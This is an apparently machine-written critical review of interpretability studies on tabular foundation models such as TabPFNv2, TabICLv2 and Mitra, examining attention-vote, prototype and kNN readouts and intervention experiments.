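However, those five patients may not be very informative. The context rows' vectors contain their own labels, and by the last block each class seems to form a compact group. The nearest rows could then be close mainly because they belong to the predicted class, and their order within the group could mean little. Agreement rises only from 93% with one neighbour to 94% with ten, as one would expect if the groups are compact. Neighbours from the first block may reflect the patients' features better, but they match the model's prediction less often.

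*Localized TabICLv2* (Guta, 2026) gives separate evidence that nearby rows matter. Guta used the row vectors from before the in-context blocks to find each query row's nearest context rows, and gave the model only those rows. Guta then retrained part of the network, and this version kept 98.64% of the full model's accuracy on the classification tasks of the TabArena benchmark. Nearby rows can therefore supply nearly all the information needed for the model's predictions. But the in-context blocks still process the selected rows, and the retraining changed the model, so the result does not show that the original model predicts by counting the labels of a query row's neighbours.

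### Good choices, poor probabilities

Both rules reproduce TabICLv2's choice of class much better than its probabilities.

| Readout at the last block | Accuracy | ECE | Log loss (NLL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native output | 0.864 | 0.042 | 0.303 |
| Prototype | 0.854 | 0.463 | 1.058 |
| kNN | 0.856 | 0.115 | 2.840 |

The prototype rule must be badly underconfident, because overconfidence alone could produce an ECE of at most 0.146 at this accuracy, and the rule's ECE is far higher. If the rule were underconfident in every bin, its mean confidence would be about 0.39, even though 85% of its predictions are correct.

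Much of this probably comes from the formula above and not from the vectors. If a query row is 10.0 from one class mean and 10.5 from another, the formula gives the closer class a probability of 0.62. With squared distances, that probability is above 0.9999. Biloš and colleagues give the plain distance in one description of the rule and the squared distance in another. They also use cosine distance, $1-\cos$, which ranges only from 0 to 2 and so limits the top probability to 0.45 when there are ten classes. A fitted temperature could correct the scale without changing which class ranks first, but they report none for the prototype rule.

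The kNN rule's log loss probably has a different cause: on some rows, the true class gets no votes. If the software replaces these zero probabilities with $10^{-15}$, such rows would need to make up only about 8% of the data to produce a log loss of 2.84. The ECE suggests that kNN is overconfident. If it were overconfident in every bin, its mean confidence would be about 0.97, and the neighbours would nearly always be unanimous.

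### Exchanging the rules

If the models use different readouts, a rule that suits one should fail on the other. Biloš and colleagues tested this by applying each rule to both models. The linear head in the last column is a logistic regression they fitted to the final vectors.

| Model | Native | Attention vote | kNN, $k=5$ | Prototype | Linear head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2 | 0.854 | **0.804** | 0.547 | 0.523 | 0.617 |
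| TabICLv2 | 0.864 | 0.470 | 0.856 | **0.854** | 0.859 |

The prototype rule loses 33 points on TabPFNv2 (95% interval 25 to 41), and the vote loses 40 points on TabICLv2 (31 to 48). kNN works better on Mitra's hidden vectors than on TabPFNv2's, but worse than on TabICLv2's. The prototype rule's predictions on TabPFNv2 and TabICLv2 agree on only 54% of rows, although the models' own predictions agree on 93%.

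The 33-point loss probably exaggerates how poorly class means work for TabPFNv2. Biloš and colleagues applied the kNN and prototype rules to TabPFNv2's final vectors, where linear probes also do much worse than at layers 9 and 10.

They tried choosing the best layer separately for each dataset, but this lowered the prototype rule's accuracy on TabPFNv2 from 0.523 to 0.305. Choosing by accuracy on the query rows could not have done worse than always using the last layer. The chosen layer was typically layer 0, which suggests that they compared layers using held-out context rows. The label cells of those rows contain their own labels, so even layer 0 would appear very accurate. The experiment therefore doesn't measure how well the prototype rule works at layer 9.

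The vote failed on TabICLv2 when Biloš and colleagues used the block with the sharpest attention on each dataset. It was less accurate than always guessing the most common class, which would be right 50% of the time. On the ten-class dataset mfeat-karhunen, the vote was right on only 4% of rows, while random guessing would be right on about 10%. Choosing the best block for each dataset raised the average accuracy to 60.1%, still 26 points below the model's.

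Accuracy below chance suggests that the attention contains information about the class but that the vote uses it in reverse. Another analysis supports this. Biloš and colleagues measured how much attention goes to rows of the same class, minus the amount expected from how close those rows are. The difference was positive on none of the 49 datasets and significantly negative on 43. Attention weights also had almost no rank correlation with distance, below 0.08 in every block. TabICLv2's attention may still be useful for prediction, but attention to a class does not count as support for that class.

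Biloš and colleagues also passed the hidden vectors from each TabICLv2 block through the model's final output projection and compared the result with the model's prediction on ten datasets. The best correlation was 0.46, at block 9. They present this as evidence against a vote in TabICLv2, contrasting it with 0.89 for TabPFNv2's vote. But the two correlations are not comparable, because the TabICLv2 test uses no attention weights and is therefore closer to the logit lens than to an attention vote.

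The result for the last block also looks wrong. The output head turns that block's vectors into the model's prediction, so decoding them properly should give a correlation of 1, but the reported value is 0.23. The test may have used only part of the head, which would make its results for the other blocks hard to interpret as well.

### Earlier releases of TabICL

*TabICL* (Qu, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first version of the model, which also compresses each row to a vector before in-context learning. Biloš and colleagues repeated their comparison on that version and on the intermediate release 1.1.

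| Release | Native | Prototype | kNN | Attention vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabICL v1 | 0.852 | 0.828 | 0.836 | 0.590 |
| TabICL v1.1 | 0.852 | 0.830 | 0.842 | 0.626 |
| TabICLv2 | 0.864 | 0.854 | 0.856 | 0.470 |

In all three releases, kNN is slightly ahead of the prototype rule and the vote is far behind. The prototype rule loses more accuracy on the older releases, at 2.4 and 2.2 points, but stays within the three-point limit. Its calibration is poor in every release, with an ECE above 0.41. Because the pattern repeats across releases, it is unlikely to be an accident of one training run. However, the releases share most of their design, so the replication provides little evidence about other models that compress rows.

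### Predicting numbers with TabICLv2

When the target is a number, there are no classes to average, but kNN can predict the mean target of the nearest rows. Biloš and colleagues tested this on ten datasets, where TabICLv2's regression version has an $R^2$ of 0.805. With $k=10$, the results are:

| kNN on | Correlation with the model | $R^2$ against true values |
|---|---|---|
| Raw columns, Euclidean | 0.689 | 0.433 |
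| Final vectors, cosine | 0.830 | 0.519 |
| Final vectors, Euclidean | 0.871 | 0.566 |

The best correlation passes the 0.85 threshold used for classification, but the rule explains far less of the variation in the true values than the model does. Nearby rows can therefore only roughly approximate the predicted number.

A linear probe does much worse. Its $R^2$ is at most 0.06 at any layer and falls to −0.47 at the last, where always predicting the average target would be more accurate. The form of the output may be part of the reason. Qu and colleagues explain that the regression model's final MLP produces 999 quantiles, which describe a distribution of possible values. The vectors that feed it need not store the predicted number along any one direction.

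The attention-weighted average of the context rows' targets also fails to match the model's predictions reliably. Its correlation with them reaches 0.73 at block 9 but is negative at five of the twelve blocks. Biloš and colleagues elsewhere list the same correlations as results for a "prototype-style" prediction, but they give only the attention-weighted formula.

Even at block 9, this average has an $R^2$ of only 0.06, because the attention is almost uniform. Its entropy is between 6.53 and 6.66 at every block, while uniform attention would average about 6.7 for tables of these sizes. For example, if the targets range from 50 to 150 and average 100, nearly uniform weights might give predictions between 99 and 101, which could rise and fall with the model's predictions and still be useless as estimates.

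## Mitra and regression models: where the match moves or weakens

Mitra works cell by cell, like TabPFNv2, and a vote based on its attention matches its predictions about as closely as TabPFNv2's does. But the best layer for the vote differs between two releases of Mitra with the same architecture. In TabPFNv2's regression version, attention spreads over many more rows than in the classifier, and the vote matches the predictions less reliably.

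### Recovering Mitra's attention weights

Mitra's code does not return its attention weights. It calls a PyTorch routine that can fuse the steps of attention into one fast operation and outputs only the weighted average of the values. Biloš and colleagues therefore added a separate calculation that recomputes the softmax from the same queries and keys and stores the weights. The network still uses the routine's own output, so Mitra's predictions stay the same.

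The vote averages the stored weights over all heads and all slots of a row, where a slot holds either one feature or the label:

$$\text{vote}(c)=\frac{1}{4S}\sum_{h=1}^{4}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c}\alpha_i^{(h,s)}$$

Here $S$ is the number of slots and $\alpha_i^{(h,s)}$ is the query row's attention to context row $i$ in head $h$ and slot $s$. If the average includes the label slot, a table with 20 features has 21 slots and 84 sets of weights. The label slot then contributes less than 5% of the vote, whereas TabPFNv2's vote presumably uses only the label column.

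### How closely the vote matches

At layer 9 of Mitra's first version, the vote's mean correlation with the native probabilities is 0.89. Biloš and colleagues measured these accuracies on the 49 classification datasets, with one random seed per dataset:

| Readout of Mitra v1 at layer 9 | Accuracy | Points below native |
|---|---|---|
| Native output | 0.860 | |
| Attention vote | 0.815 | 4.5 |
| Cosine kNN, $k=5$ | 0.789 | 7.0 |
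| Linear head | 0.776 | 8.3 |
| Prototype | 0.769 | 9.0 |

Mitra's vote is the best of the four rules, but its gap exceeds the three-point limit, and Biloš and colleagues accept that it is not fully faithful. They call TabPFNv2's vote faithful, although it has the same mean correlation and a slightly larger gap of 5.0 points. On these two measures, there is no reason to trust Mitra's vote less than TabPFNv2's.

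The paper suggests that the gap arises because column attention mixes label and feature information within each row before layer 9, whereas the vote counts only labels. This is plausible, but TabPFNv2 also has column attention in every block. The vote also skips everything after layer 9, which could contribute to the gap, and no experiment separates the two possible causes.

Restricting the vote to the label slot made it worse at every layer. The best accuracy was about 0.74, at layer 12 of version 1.1. This fits the idea that column attention spreads the relevant information over many slots, though averaging many noisy sets of weights could also improve the vote by itself.

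### The best layer depends on the weights

Versions 1 and 1.1 have the same 12-layer structure but different training data. In version 1, the vote is almost equally accurate at layers 8, 9, 10 and 12. In version 1.1, it is most accurate at layer 12, where it reaches 0.810 on 42 datasets, 3.4 points below the native output. At layer 9, it is another 7.7 points lower.

The best layer therefore depends on the trained weights rather than the architecture. Biloš and colleagues say they used version 1 in their main text because its layer 9 suits both the vote and the linear probe. So it means little that they name "layer 9" for both Mitra and TabPFNv2. The two layers are also at different depths, since Mitra's layers are numbered from 1 to 12 in these results and TabPFNv2's from 0 to 11.

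The table compares the vote with rules that use hidden vectors. Here, kNN agreement is the share of query rows on which cosine kNN with $k=5$ picks the same class as Mitra.

| Layer | Vote accuracy, v1 | Probe accuracy, v1 | kNN agreement, v1 | Probe accuracy, v1.1 | kNN agreement, v1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | | 0.576 | 0.640 | 0.430 | 0.525 |
| 3 | | 0.698 | 0.763 | 0.667 | 0.758 |
| 5 | | 0.731 | 0.808 | 0.746 | 0.833 |
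| 7 | | 0.759 | **0.845** | 0.771 | **0.847** |
| 8 | 0.778 | 0.771 | 0.836 | 0.774 | 0.831 |
| 9 | **0.779** | **0.777** | 0.831 | **0.784** | 0.821 |
| 10 | 0.777 | 0.718 | 0.750 | 0.702 | 0.700 |
| 11 | about 0.71 | 0.753 | 0.830 | 0.685 | 0.671 |
| 12 | 0.778 | 0.676 | 0.777 | 0.673 | 0.706 |

These results cover 45 datasets, on which version 1 has a native accuracy of 0.827. They can't come from the same runs that gave 0.860 on 49 datasets, because the four extra datasets would then need an average accuracy above 1. Biloš and colleagues used only 300 context rows per dataset in another Mitra experiment and may have done so here. The table is useful for comparing layers with one another, but its values shouldn't be compared with the earlier figures.

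Mitra's probe accuracy rises gradually, although Biloš and colleagues describe it as a late jump like TabPFNv2's. From layer 8 to layer 9 it gains at most one point in either version, against 31 points in TabPFNv2. The two models' probes may also have used different inputs. For Mitra, Biloš and colleagues averaged each row's feature cells and left out the label slot, whereas TabPFNv2's probes appear to have used the label cell.

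Agreement between kNN and Mitra peaks at layer 7 in both versions and drops sharply at layer 10. It recovers at layer 11 in version 1 but stays low in version 1.1. Even the peak, about 85%, is only a few points above the 81% to 82% agreement that kNN on the raw columns reaches with TabPFNv2 and TabICLv2.

In version 1, the vote's accuracy follows the kNN results from the layer before. kNN is poor at layer 10, and the vote is poor at layer 11. Row attention at layer 11 compares the vectors that layer 10 produced, so it probably has more difficulty finding similar rows when they are no longer close together in those vectors.

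Version 1.1 does not follow this pattern. Its vote works best at layer 12, where it agrees with Mitra on 89% of rows, while kNN on the vectors entering that layer agrees on only 67%. The query and key matrices must use information that plain cosine similarity between the averaged vectors does not capture. Linear probes would also have been a poor way to find the vote's best layer, since they peak at layer 9 in both versions.

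### Newer weights and fine-tuning

Tao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitra-v2 Technical Report*, kept the architecture and 75.7 million parameters of the original Mitra classifier but changed the optimiser and the synthetic training tables. The tables now have up to 5,120 context rows instead of 512, and up to 50 features instead of 16. AutoGluon's *Mitra-v2 Classifier* page describes the new weights as a drop-in replacement for the old ones, so code that computes a layer-9 vote should run on them without an error, even if the best layer for the vote has moved.

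The recommended way to use Mitra-v2 is to fine-tune eight copies of the model for 50 steps on the user's table and average their predictions. Each copy has its own weights, so explaining the averaged prediction would require a vote from every copy. Biloš and colleagues switched off such averaging and studied Mitra as a single model.

### A vote over numbers

For regression, the natural counterpart of the vote is the attention-weighted mean of the context rows' targets:

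$$\hat y=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bar\alpha_i\,y_i$$

where $\bar\alpha_i$ is the attention to context row $i$, averaged over heads. If three houses sold for 200, 300 and 400 thousand and have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the estimate is 270 thousand. It always lies between the lowest and highest context targets.

In TabPFNv2's regression version, the largest attention weight at layer 9 is about 0.26, compared with 0.925 in the classifier. The attention entropy is about 3.8, equivalent to about 45 equally weighted rows, compared with about six in the classifier. Uniform attention over these tables would spread across about 800 rows, so the regression attention is still more concentrated than uniform, although Biloš and colleagues call it close to uniform.

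Collins and colleagues' analysis of a single head suggests that softer attention makes sense when the targets are noisy. But softer attention also makes the vote less useful as an explanation, because a reader can't learn much from a list of 45 houses.

Regression attention is sharpest at layers 6 and 7 on most datasets. Biloš and colleagues report the vote only at layer 9, so an earlier layer might match the model better. Their results for the ten regression datasets are below. The second column gives the model's own $R^2$ against the true values, and the others compare the vote with the model's predictions.

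| Dataset | Model's $R^2$ | Pearson $r$ | Spearman | $z$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fiat-500 | 0.867 | 0.965 | 0.908 | 3.1 |
| Moneyball | 0.947 | 0.945 | 0.981 | 2.0 |
| cars | 0.952 | 0.941 | 0.880 | 4.1 |
| airfoil | 0.964 | 0.917 | 0.921 | 5.3 |
| QSAR-fish | 0.648 | 0.908 | 0.918 | 4.4 |
| concrete | 0.936 | 0.892 | 0.926 | 5.4 |
| socmob | 0.796 | 0.840 | 0.548 | 2.9 |
| healthcare | 0.805 | 0.822 | 0.683 | 3.8 |
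| energy | 0.998 | 0.796 | 0.674 | 3.5 |
| forest-fires | −0.028 | −0.577 | −0.573 | −1.2 |

The regression vote's mean Pearson correlation is 0.745, below the required 0.85. Without forest-fires it is 0.89, about the same as for classification. Only six of the ten datasets reach 0.85 individually. Biloš and colleagues mark the regression vote as passing this criterion, but the mean passes only if forest-fires is left out.

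The energy dataset shows most clearly that the model computes something the vote, an average of neighbours, leaves out. The model predicts almost perfectly there, but the vote's correlation with its predictions is only 0.796. Since $0.796^2\approx0.63$, even the best straight-line rescaling of the vote would explain only about 63% of the variance in the model's predictions.

A high correlation doesn't guarantee accurate estimates, as TabICLv2's regression vote showed. Biloš and colleagues also mark TabPFNv2's regression vote as passing the accuracy criterion, but report no $R^2$ or average error for it.

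Models that predict a whole distribution allow a stricter test, because two distributions can have the same mean and still differ greatly in spread. AutoGluon's *Mitra-v2 Regressor* page describes a model that divides the target range into 1,000 bins, assigns each a probability and predicts the mean. One could add up the attention on the context rows whose targets fall in each bin and compare the resulting distribution with the model's.

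### Correlation when the model has learned nothing

On the forest-fires dataset, the model does slightly worse than always predicting the average target. Biloš and colleagues conclude that the vote "correctly registers as uninformative" there. But a faithful vote should match the model's predictions even when they are wrong, so the model's poor accuracy does not by itself excuse a mismatch.

A better reason to discount the result is that the predictions probably vary very little. If they are unrelated to the true values and right on average, then

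$$R^2=-\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\text{predictions})}{\operatorname{Var}(\text{targets})}$$

An $R^2$ of −0.028 would then mean that the predictions' standard deviation is about a sixth of the targets'. Correlation does not depend on how much the predictions vary. Suppose a model predicts 10.1, 10.0 and 9.9 for three rows, and the vote gives 9.9, 10.0 and 10.1. The correlation is −1, although the two differ by at most 0.2 on any row.

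The correlation of −0.577 could also easily be chance, judging by its $z$ score. If the shuffled correlations average zero, a $z$ of −1.2 implies that their standard deviation is about 0.48. Randomly re-pairing about 100 query rows would give a standard deviation of only about 0.1, so Biloš and colleagues probably shuffled the targets of the context rows instead. If attention differs between query rows in only a few ways, even a vote over shuffled targets can correlate strongly with the model's predictions, positively or negatively. By the same calculation, Moneyball's correlation of 0.945 is less impressive than airfoil's 0.917.

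It is therefore best to report the mean with and without forest-fires, and the average difference between vote and prediction alongside the correlation. A researcher who wants to exclude datasets with nearly constant predictions should set the cut-off before looking at the vote.

### Choosing a layer for a new checkpoint

Anyone using a vote should test every layer of the exact weights they use, fine-tuned or not, and compare the vote with the model's own probabilities. Biloš and colleagues instead compared the layers of Mitra version 1 by how accurately the vote predicted the true labels.

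The datasets used to choose the layer should not also supply the final score. With 50 datasets, one could choose the layer on 40, score it on the other ten, and repeat until every dataset has been tested once. For version 1 of Mitra, the chosen layer might well vary among 8, 9, 10 and 12 from one split to the next. This would not harm the score, but it would be a reason not to call any one of them the layer where Mitra forms its prediction.

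Someone with only one table can choose the layer on half of the query rows and test it on the rest. This needs no extra labels, because the vote only has to match the model's predictions.

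## What interventions show about the readouts

A vote can match a model's predictions closely without influencing them. The attention at layer 9 might only reflect a class that earlier layers have already computed. Experimenters test whether a prediction depends on some part of the network by changing that part and checking whether the prediction changes.

Such an experiment can test whether a component is necessary, meaning that predictions fail without it, or sufficient, meaning that they survive when everything else is disabled. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, give a score for each:

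$$\text{Necessity}(S)=1-\frac{M(S\text{ replaced})}{M(\text{intact})},\qquad \text{Sufficiency}(S)=\frac{M(\text{all but }S\text{ replaced})}{M(\text{intact})}$$

Here $S$ is the component and $M$ is average performance, such as accuracy. Replacing a component means overwriting its activity with reference values, such as zeros or averages.

Neither necessity nor sufficiency implies the other. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates this with logic gates. If an output needs both A and B, removing either one breaks it, but neither is enough alone. If either A or B alone is enough, removing just one changes nothing. For the vote, the component in question is the attention from query rows to context rows at layer 9. Many parts of a network can be necessary at once, so the claim that the vote sums up how TabPFNv2 predicts also needs evidence that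 this attention is sufficient.

### Flattening the attention at layer 9

Biloš and colleagues replaced every layer-9 attention weight in TabPFNv2 with $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of context rows. Accuracy fell from 0.874 to 0.488, which gives a necessity score of 0.44. They compare the result with 0.498, the accuracy of always guessing the most common class, but that baseline comes from a different set of datasets. It covers 49 datasets, on which the model's accuracy is 0.854, while the starting accuracy of 0.874 comes from a panel of ten. In another ten-dataset experiment with the same starting accuracy, shuffling the context labels lowered it to 0.497, so making one layer's attention uniform reduces accuracy about as much as breaking the link between rows and labels.

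This result agrees with the vote rule. Under uniform weights, each class's vote is its share of the context rows, so the rule picks the most common class for every query row. The model's accuracy falls to roughly the level that always picking this class would produce. Checking the damaged model's predictions row by row would show whether it does so.

The regression version of TabPFNv2 does not behave as the rule implies. A uniform vote over numbers returns the average target for every query row, which would give an $R^2$ of about zero, but the model's $R^2$ falls only from 0.789 to 0.585. The model must therefore get much of its information about the target another way, possibly through the sharper attention at layers 6 and 7.

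Biloš and colleagues attribute the smaller drop to regression attention already being close to uniform, so that flattening it removes little. But if the prediction were a vote at layer 9, flattening would make the prediction constant, however close to uniform the weights had been. Small departures from uniform attention can also matter a great deal. TabICLv2's regression attention is even closer to uniform, yet flattening it in the first in-context block lowers the average $R^2$ from 0.805 to 0.029, although the effect varies widely between datasets.

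Even for classification, the drop may overstate how much TabPFNv2 needs layer 9. Flattened attention adds an average of all context rows to every query row, and the later layers may process that unfamiliar input badly. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend replacing activations with those from another real input, which tends to keep the network closer to its normal state. When Balef and colleagues skipped late layers of TabPFNv2 instead of flattening the attention in them, the layers that followed usually compensated.

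### Removing MLPs and single heads

On the same panel, Biloš and colleagues switched off the MLP in one block and left the attention unchanged. Accuracy fell to 0.415, the single figure they report for any of the twelve blocks. They conclude that layer-9 attention is necessary but not sufficient.

The meaning of this drop depends on which block the MLP is in. The MLPs in blocks 0 to 8 help build the vectors that layer 9 compares, so switching one off changes the attention and therefore the vote, and the damaged model's predictions might still match that changed vote. The MLPs in blocks 9 to 11 run after the attention at layer 9, so switching one off leaves the vote unchanged, yet the model's accuracy halves. The late MLPs must therefore do something that the output head depends on, such as converting the result of the attention into a form the head can use.

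The 0.415 figure is hard to reconcile with other results, though. Retrained probes lost fewer than ten points for nine of the twelve MLPs. A retrained probe can adapt to changed coordinates and the output head can't, which may explain part of the gap. But twelve blocks are unlikely to give the same accuracy, and if 0.415 is their average, at most five can be nearly harmless to switch off. The figure could also come from switching off all the MLPs at once, which would make it much weaker evidence about each one.

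Removing a single layer-9 head does far less damage. The table shows the average loss and the correlation between each head's own vote and the model's output. Both rows come from ten datasets, but they may not be the same ten.

| Layer-9 head | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of its vote with the output | 0.93 | 0.41 | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.19 | 0.86 |
| Accuracy points lost without it | 3.1 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

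Heads 3 and 5 correlate strongly with the model's output, but removing them barely hurts its performance. Removing head 1 hurts performance more than removing either of them, even though head 1 correlates only weakly with the output. A head's correlation with the output is therefore a poor guide to whether the model depends on it.

The losses from flattening each of the six heads separately add up to 4.7 points, while flattening all six together causes a loss of 38.6. The heads probably compensate for one another, as in the gate where either A or B is enough. Heimersheim and Nanda describe "backup heads" in language models, which do little until another head fails and so make that head look less important than it is. The averages also hide some large effects, since removing one head caused a loss of 17.3 points in the worst case.

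Removing a single head distinguishes layer 9 from the other layers less clearly than flattening does. The largest loss from removing one head in each run averages 3.9 points at layer 9, 3.1 at layer 8 and 1.2 at layer 10. The largest loss in any run, 20.4 points, occurs at layer 8.

### Restoring a clean state

Activation patching works in the opposite direction. The experimenter runs the model on an intact input and stores its hidden vectors, then runs it on a corrupted input and overwrites some of the vectors with the stored ones. The score is the share of the lost accuracy that returns:

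$$\text{Recovery}=\frac{\text{patched}-\text{corrupted}}{\text{intact}-\text{corrupted}}$$

Biloš and colleagues corrupted TabPFNv2 in two ways. Shuffling the context labels reduced accuracy to 0.497, and knocking out block 0 reduced it to 0.443. Restoring the state at block 0, 5 or 9 brought accuracy back to 0.874 in every case, a recovery of 100%.

This result is close to automatic, because if the patch restores every vector at a block, the rest of the network receives exactly the input it had in the intact run and must produce the same output. This holds at any block and for any algorithm. Biloš and colleagues give essentially this explanation for their regression results, where recovery is also 100% on average. Heimersheim and Nanda warn of a milder version of the problem. A patched component in a late layer has already "seen clean versions" of everything before it, so a successful patch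 doesn't show that the earlier components were unimportant.

One patch failed: restoring the output of TabICLv2's last column-processing step after a label shuffle raised accuracy only from 0.502 to 0.538. Biloš and colleagues attribute this to the step's role in compressing each row into a vector. A simpler explanation is that TabICLv2 adds the context labels again after this step, so the shuffled labels enter the network later than the patch.

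### Uniform attention in TabICLv2

TabICLv2 tolerates flattened attention in any small part of its in-context stack. Flattening block 0 costs 2.3 points on average, and flattening block 11 costs 0.2. No pair of neighbouring blocks costs more than 3.9. Larger groups matter more:

| Blocks with uniform attention | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 0.862 |
| First three | 0.810 |
| Last three | 0.804 |
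| First six | 0.789 |
| Last six | 0.737 |
| All twelve | 0.572 |

Flattening all twelve blocks causes an average loss of 29 points, more than the combined 20 points lost when each half is flattened separately, so each half can apparently partly compensate for the loss of the other. The loss varies widely by dataset. Of the 48 datasets other than the synthetic sign_1d, twelve lose at most five points, while MiceProtein loses 78.

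Biloš and colleagues also write that at least 46 of the 49 datasets stay within one point for every pair of blocks. That can't be right for blocks 0 and 1, where the median loss is 1.3 points.

These experiments show that TabICLv2 needs to compare rows somewhere in the stack but doesn't depend on any one block to do it. They don't test the prototype rule, which concerns the stack's output vectors, regardless of how the model computes them.

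### Row attention in Mitra

Biloš and colleagues switched off row attention in all twelve layers of Mitra, and accuracy on the balance-scale dataset fell from about 0.95 to 0.08. When they switched off column attention instead, accuracy fell to 0.46, about what always guessing the most common class would achieve.

The 0.08 accuracy probably comes from the model predicting the rare class for every row, though they read it as systematic misclassification. Balance-scale has 288 rows in each of two classes and 49 in the third, so a model that always picked the third would be right on 8% of rows. Row attention is Mitra's only route from context rows to query rows, so without it the model has no access to the labels and would naturally make the same guess for every row. Any in-context method would fail in the same way, whether it voted, compared class means or did something else.

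In a more specific test, Biloš and colleagues replaced Mitra's layers one at a time with a step that passes its input on unchanged. In version 1, removing the first layer lowered performance by 15.8 points on average, and removing any other layer lowered it by no more than about two. This result is less favourable to the vote, because it shows that layer 9, where they read off the vote, is not necessary for most of version 1's predictions. It fits the earlier finding that the vote is about equally accurate at layers 8, 9, 10 and 12. Several late layers seem to hold similar information, and the model can do without any one of them.

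### Keeping only the vote

Biloš and colleagues' fourth criterion requires a rule to keep matching the model after an intervention that preserves only the components the rule names. They mark all three models' classification rules as passing, but they list a different kind of evidence.

| Rule | Intervention listed as evidence | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2's vote | Uniform attention at layer 9 | Disables the named component |
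| TabICLv2's prototype rule | Exchanging rules between models | Leaves the networks unchanged |
| Mitra's vote | Switching off row attention | Disables the vote and every other use of context rows |

None of these interventions keeps the named component and disables the rest. The evidence for the votes is about whether they are necessary, but the criterion requires something closer to showing that they are sufficient.

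Biloš and colleagues suggest a test that makes attention uniform in every layer except layer 9. This would not test the vote fairly, because layer 9 compares vectors that earlier layers built, and uniform attention in those layers would spoil the vote's weights.

A fairer version would need two runs. In the first, the model runs normally and the experimenter stores the layer-9 attention weights. In the second, the experimenter inserts those weights at layer 9, replaces the query row's vectors entering that layer with an average over many query rows, and makes row attention uniform at layers 10 and 11. The MLPs can stay on, because the attention weights are now the only information they receive about this query row. If the model's predictions still follow the vote, the weights are enough to produce them. If every query row gets much the same prediction, the model was relying on something else,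 such as a provisional class from an earlier layer.

Researchers already run similar tests on other models. *Retrieval and competition* (2026), a study of a protein model, zeroed every component except a proposed group of attention components, then added MLPs to the group, to see which subset could reproduce the behaviour being studied.

The result would need a baseline, since always guessing the most common class gives a sufficiency score of 0.499/0.854, or 0.58, on the full benchmark. Barez and colleagues recommend comparing the result with random sets of components of the same size. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) turns this into a statistical test of whether the proposed components have at least a chosen probability of matching the full model better than a random set does. TabPFNv2's 72 row-attention heads would give about 156 million possible sets of six to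 sample from.

Barez and colleagues also describe an interchange test, in which the experimenter swaps a component's activity between two inputs. Suppose the model predicts that one patient is healthy and another is ill. If the vote describes the model well, swapping the two patients' layer-9 weights should swap their predictions.

### Corrupted contexts

Another approach alters the table instead of the network, targeting each readout's expected weakness. Mislabelling rows that lie close to many others should make a nearest-neighbour vote less accurate, and replacing each value with its rank within the column should do the same to a prototype rule.

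Biloš and colleagues tested these predictions on 24 classification datasets. For comparison, they trained a small standalone neural network (an MLP) and XGBoost, a widely used form of gradient-boosted trees, from scratch on each damaged table. The results table gives the average loss of accuracy in percentage points. Its last row shows a smooth transformation that preserves order.

| Change to the table | TabPFNv2 | TabICLv2 | MLP | XGBoost |
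|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped labels on central rows | 3.9 | 3.3 | 2.8 | 4.8 |
| Values replaced by ranks | 8.0 | 10.1 | 4.3 | 7.6 |
| Cube root of each value | 1.1 | 0.3 | 4.8 | 0.0 |

Their case rests on comparing the foundation models with an MLP, a neural network trained on the same damaged table, because bad data hurts any flexible classifier. They attribute any loss beyond the MLP's to the way the foundation models read out their predictions. Flipped labels and ranks cause this extra loss. Several other changes, such as extra noisy rows, hurt the MLP at least as much as the foundation models, and smooth transformations hurt it more.

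The comparison with XGBoost undermines this argument. XGBoost's decision trees split values at thresholds and neither vote by distance nor compute class means. Yet XGBoost loses more performance than both foundation models when labels are flipped, and nearly as much as TabPFNv2 under the rank intervention, so a classifier can evidently lose more than the MLP without using either readout.

The differences from the MLP are also small compared with the uncertainty. For flipped labels, the 95% interval is 2.2 to 5.7 points for TabPFNv2 and 1.6 to 4.0 for the MLP. For ranks, it is 2.4 to 15.0 points for TabPFNv2 and 1.1 to 8.4 for the MLP. Both pairs of intervals overlap. Biloš and colleagues also report that flipped labels and ranks together hurt the foundation models significantly more than two milder changes do. But XGBoost shows the same ordering, so the ordering isn't evidence for a particular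 readout either.

XGBoost unexpectedly performs worse when values are replaced by ranks. A transformation that preserves order leaves a tree's decisions essentially unchanged if it is applied in the same way to context and query rows, and XGBoost does no worse after the cube root transformation. The ranking must therefore have changed more than the spacing between values.

Ties are one possible reason, because Biloš and colleagues gave equal values different ranks based on their position in the table. Suppose a column contains 100 zeros and 100 ones, with 80 of each in the context, and all rows are ranked together with the context rows first. The context zeros get ranks 1 to 80, the query zeros 81 to 100, and the context ones 101 to 180. A tree that splits halfway between the context zeros and ones, at 90.5, puts ten of the 20 query zeros with the ones. Ranking context and query rows separately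 could also give the same value different ranks.

Results on 16 other datasets with categorical columns, where ties are common, fit this explanation. With the ranks, TabPFNv2 loses 17.2 points and TabICLv2 loses 21.0. Mitra loses only 0.4 points on the original 24 datasets, although its proposed readout is also a vote. Biloš and colleagues attribute this small loss to Mitra's input preprocessing, which suggests that the test depends heavily on how a model encodes numbers.

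None of the label-flipping attacks has a control that flips the same number of labels on randomly chosen rows, so the results don't show how much of the damage comes from the rows being central. Recomputing the vote with the flipped labels would also show whether it changes on the same query rows as the model's prediction.

### Attention between features in TabPFN-2.5

In *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN*, Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) ran interventions on a newer model, the regression version of TabPFN-2.5, which has 18 layers and three heads in each attention step. They studied attention between the features of a row, so their results concern how the model combines columns and do not test a vote over rows. (The first author is not the Gupta of *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass*.)

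The experiments used two synthetic tasks. The target was $a\cdot b+c$ in one and the square of the sum of 50 features in the other. Each head at each layer was removed, and the change in the prediction was measured in standard deviations.

| Head | Largest effect, $a\cdot b+c$ | Largest effect, squared sum |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.015 (layer 13) | 0.023 (layer 15) |
| 1 | 0.016 (layer 12) | 0.035 (layer 17) |
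| 2 | **0.076** (layer 0) | **0.074** (layer 16) |

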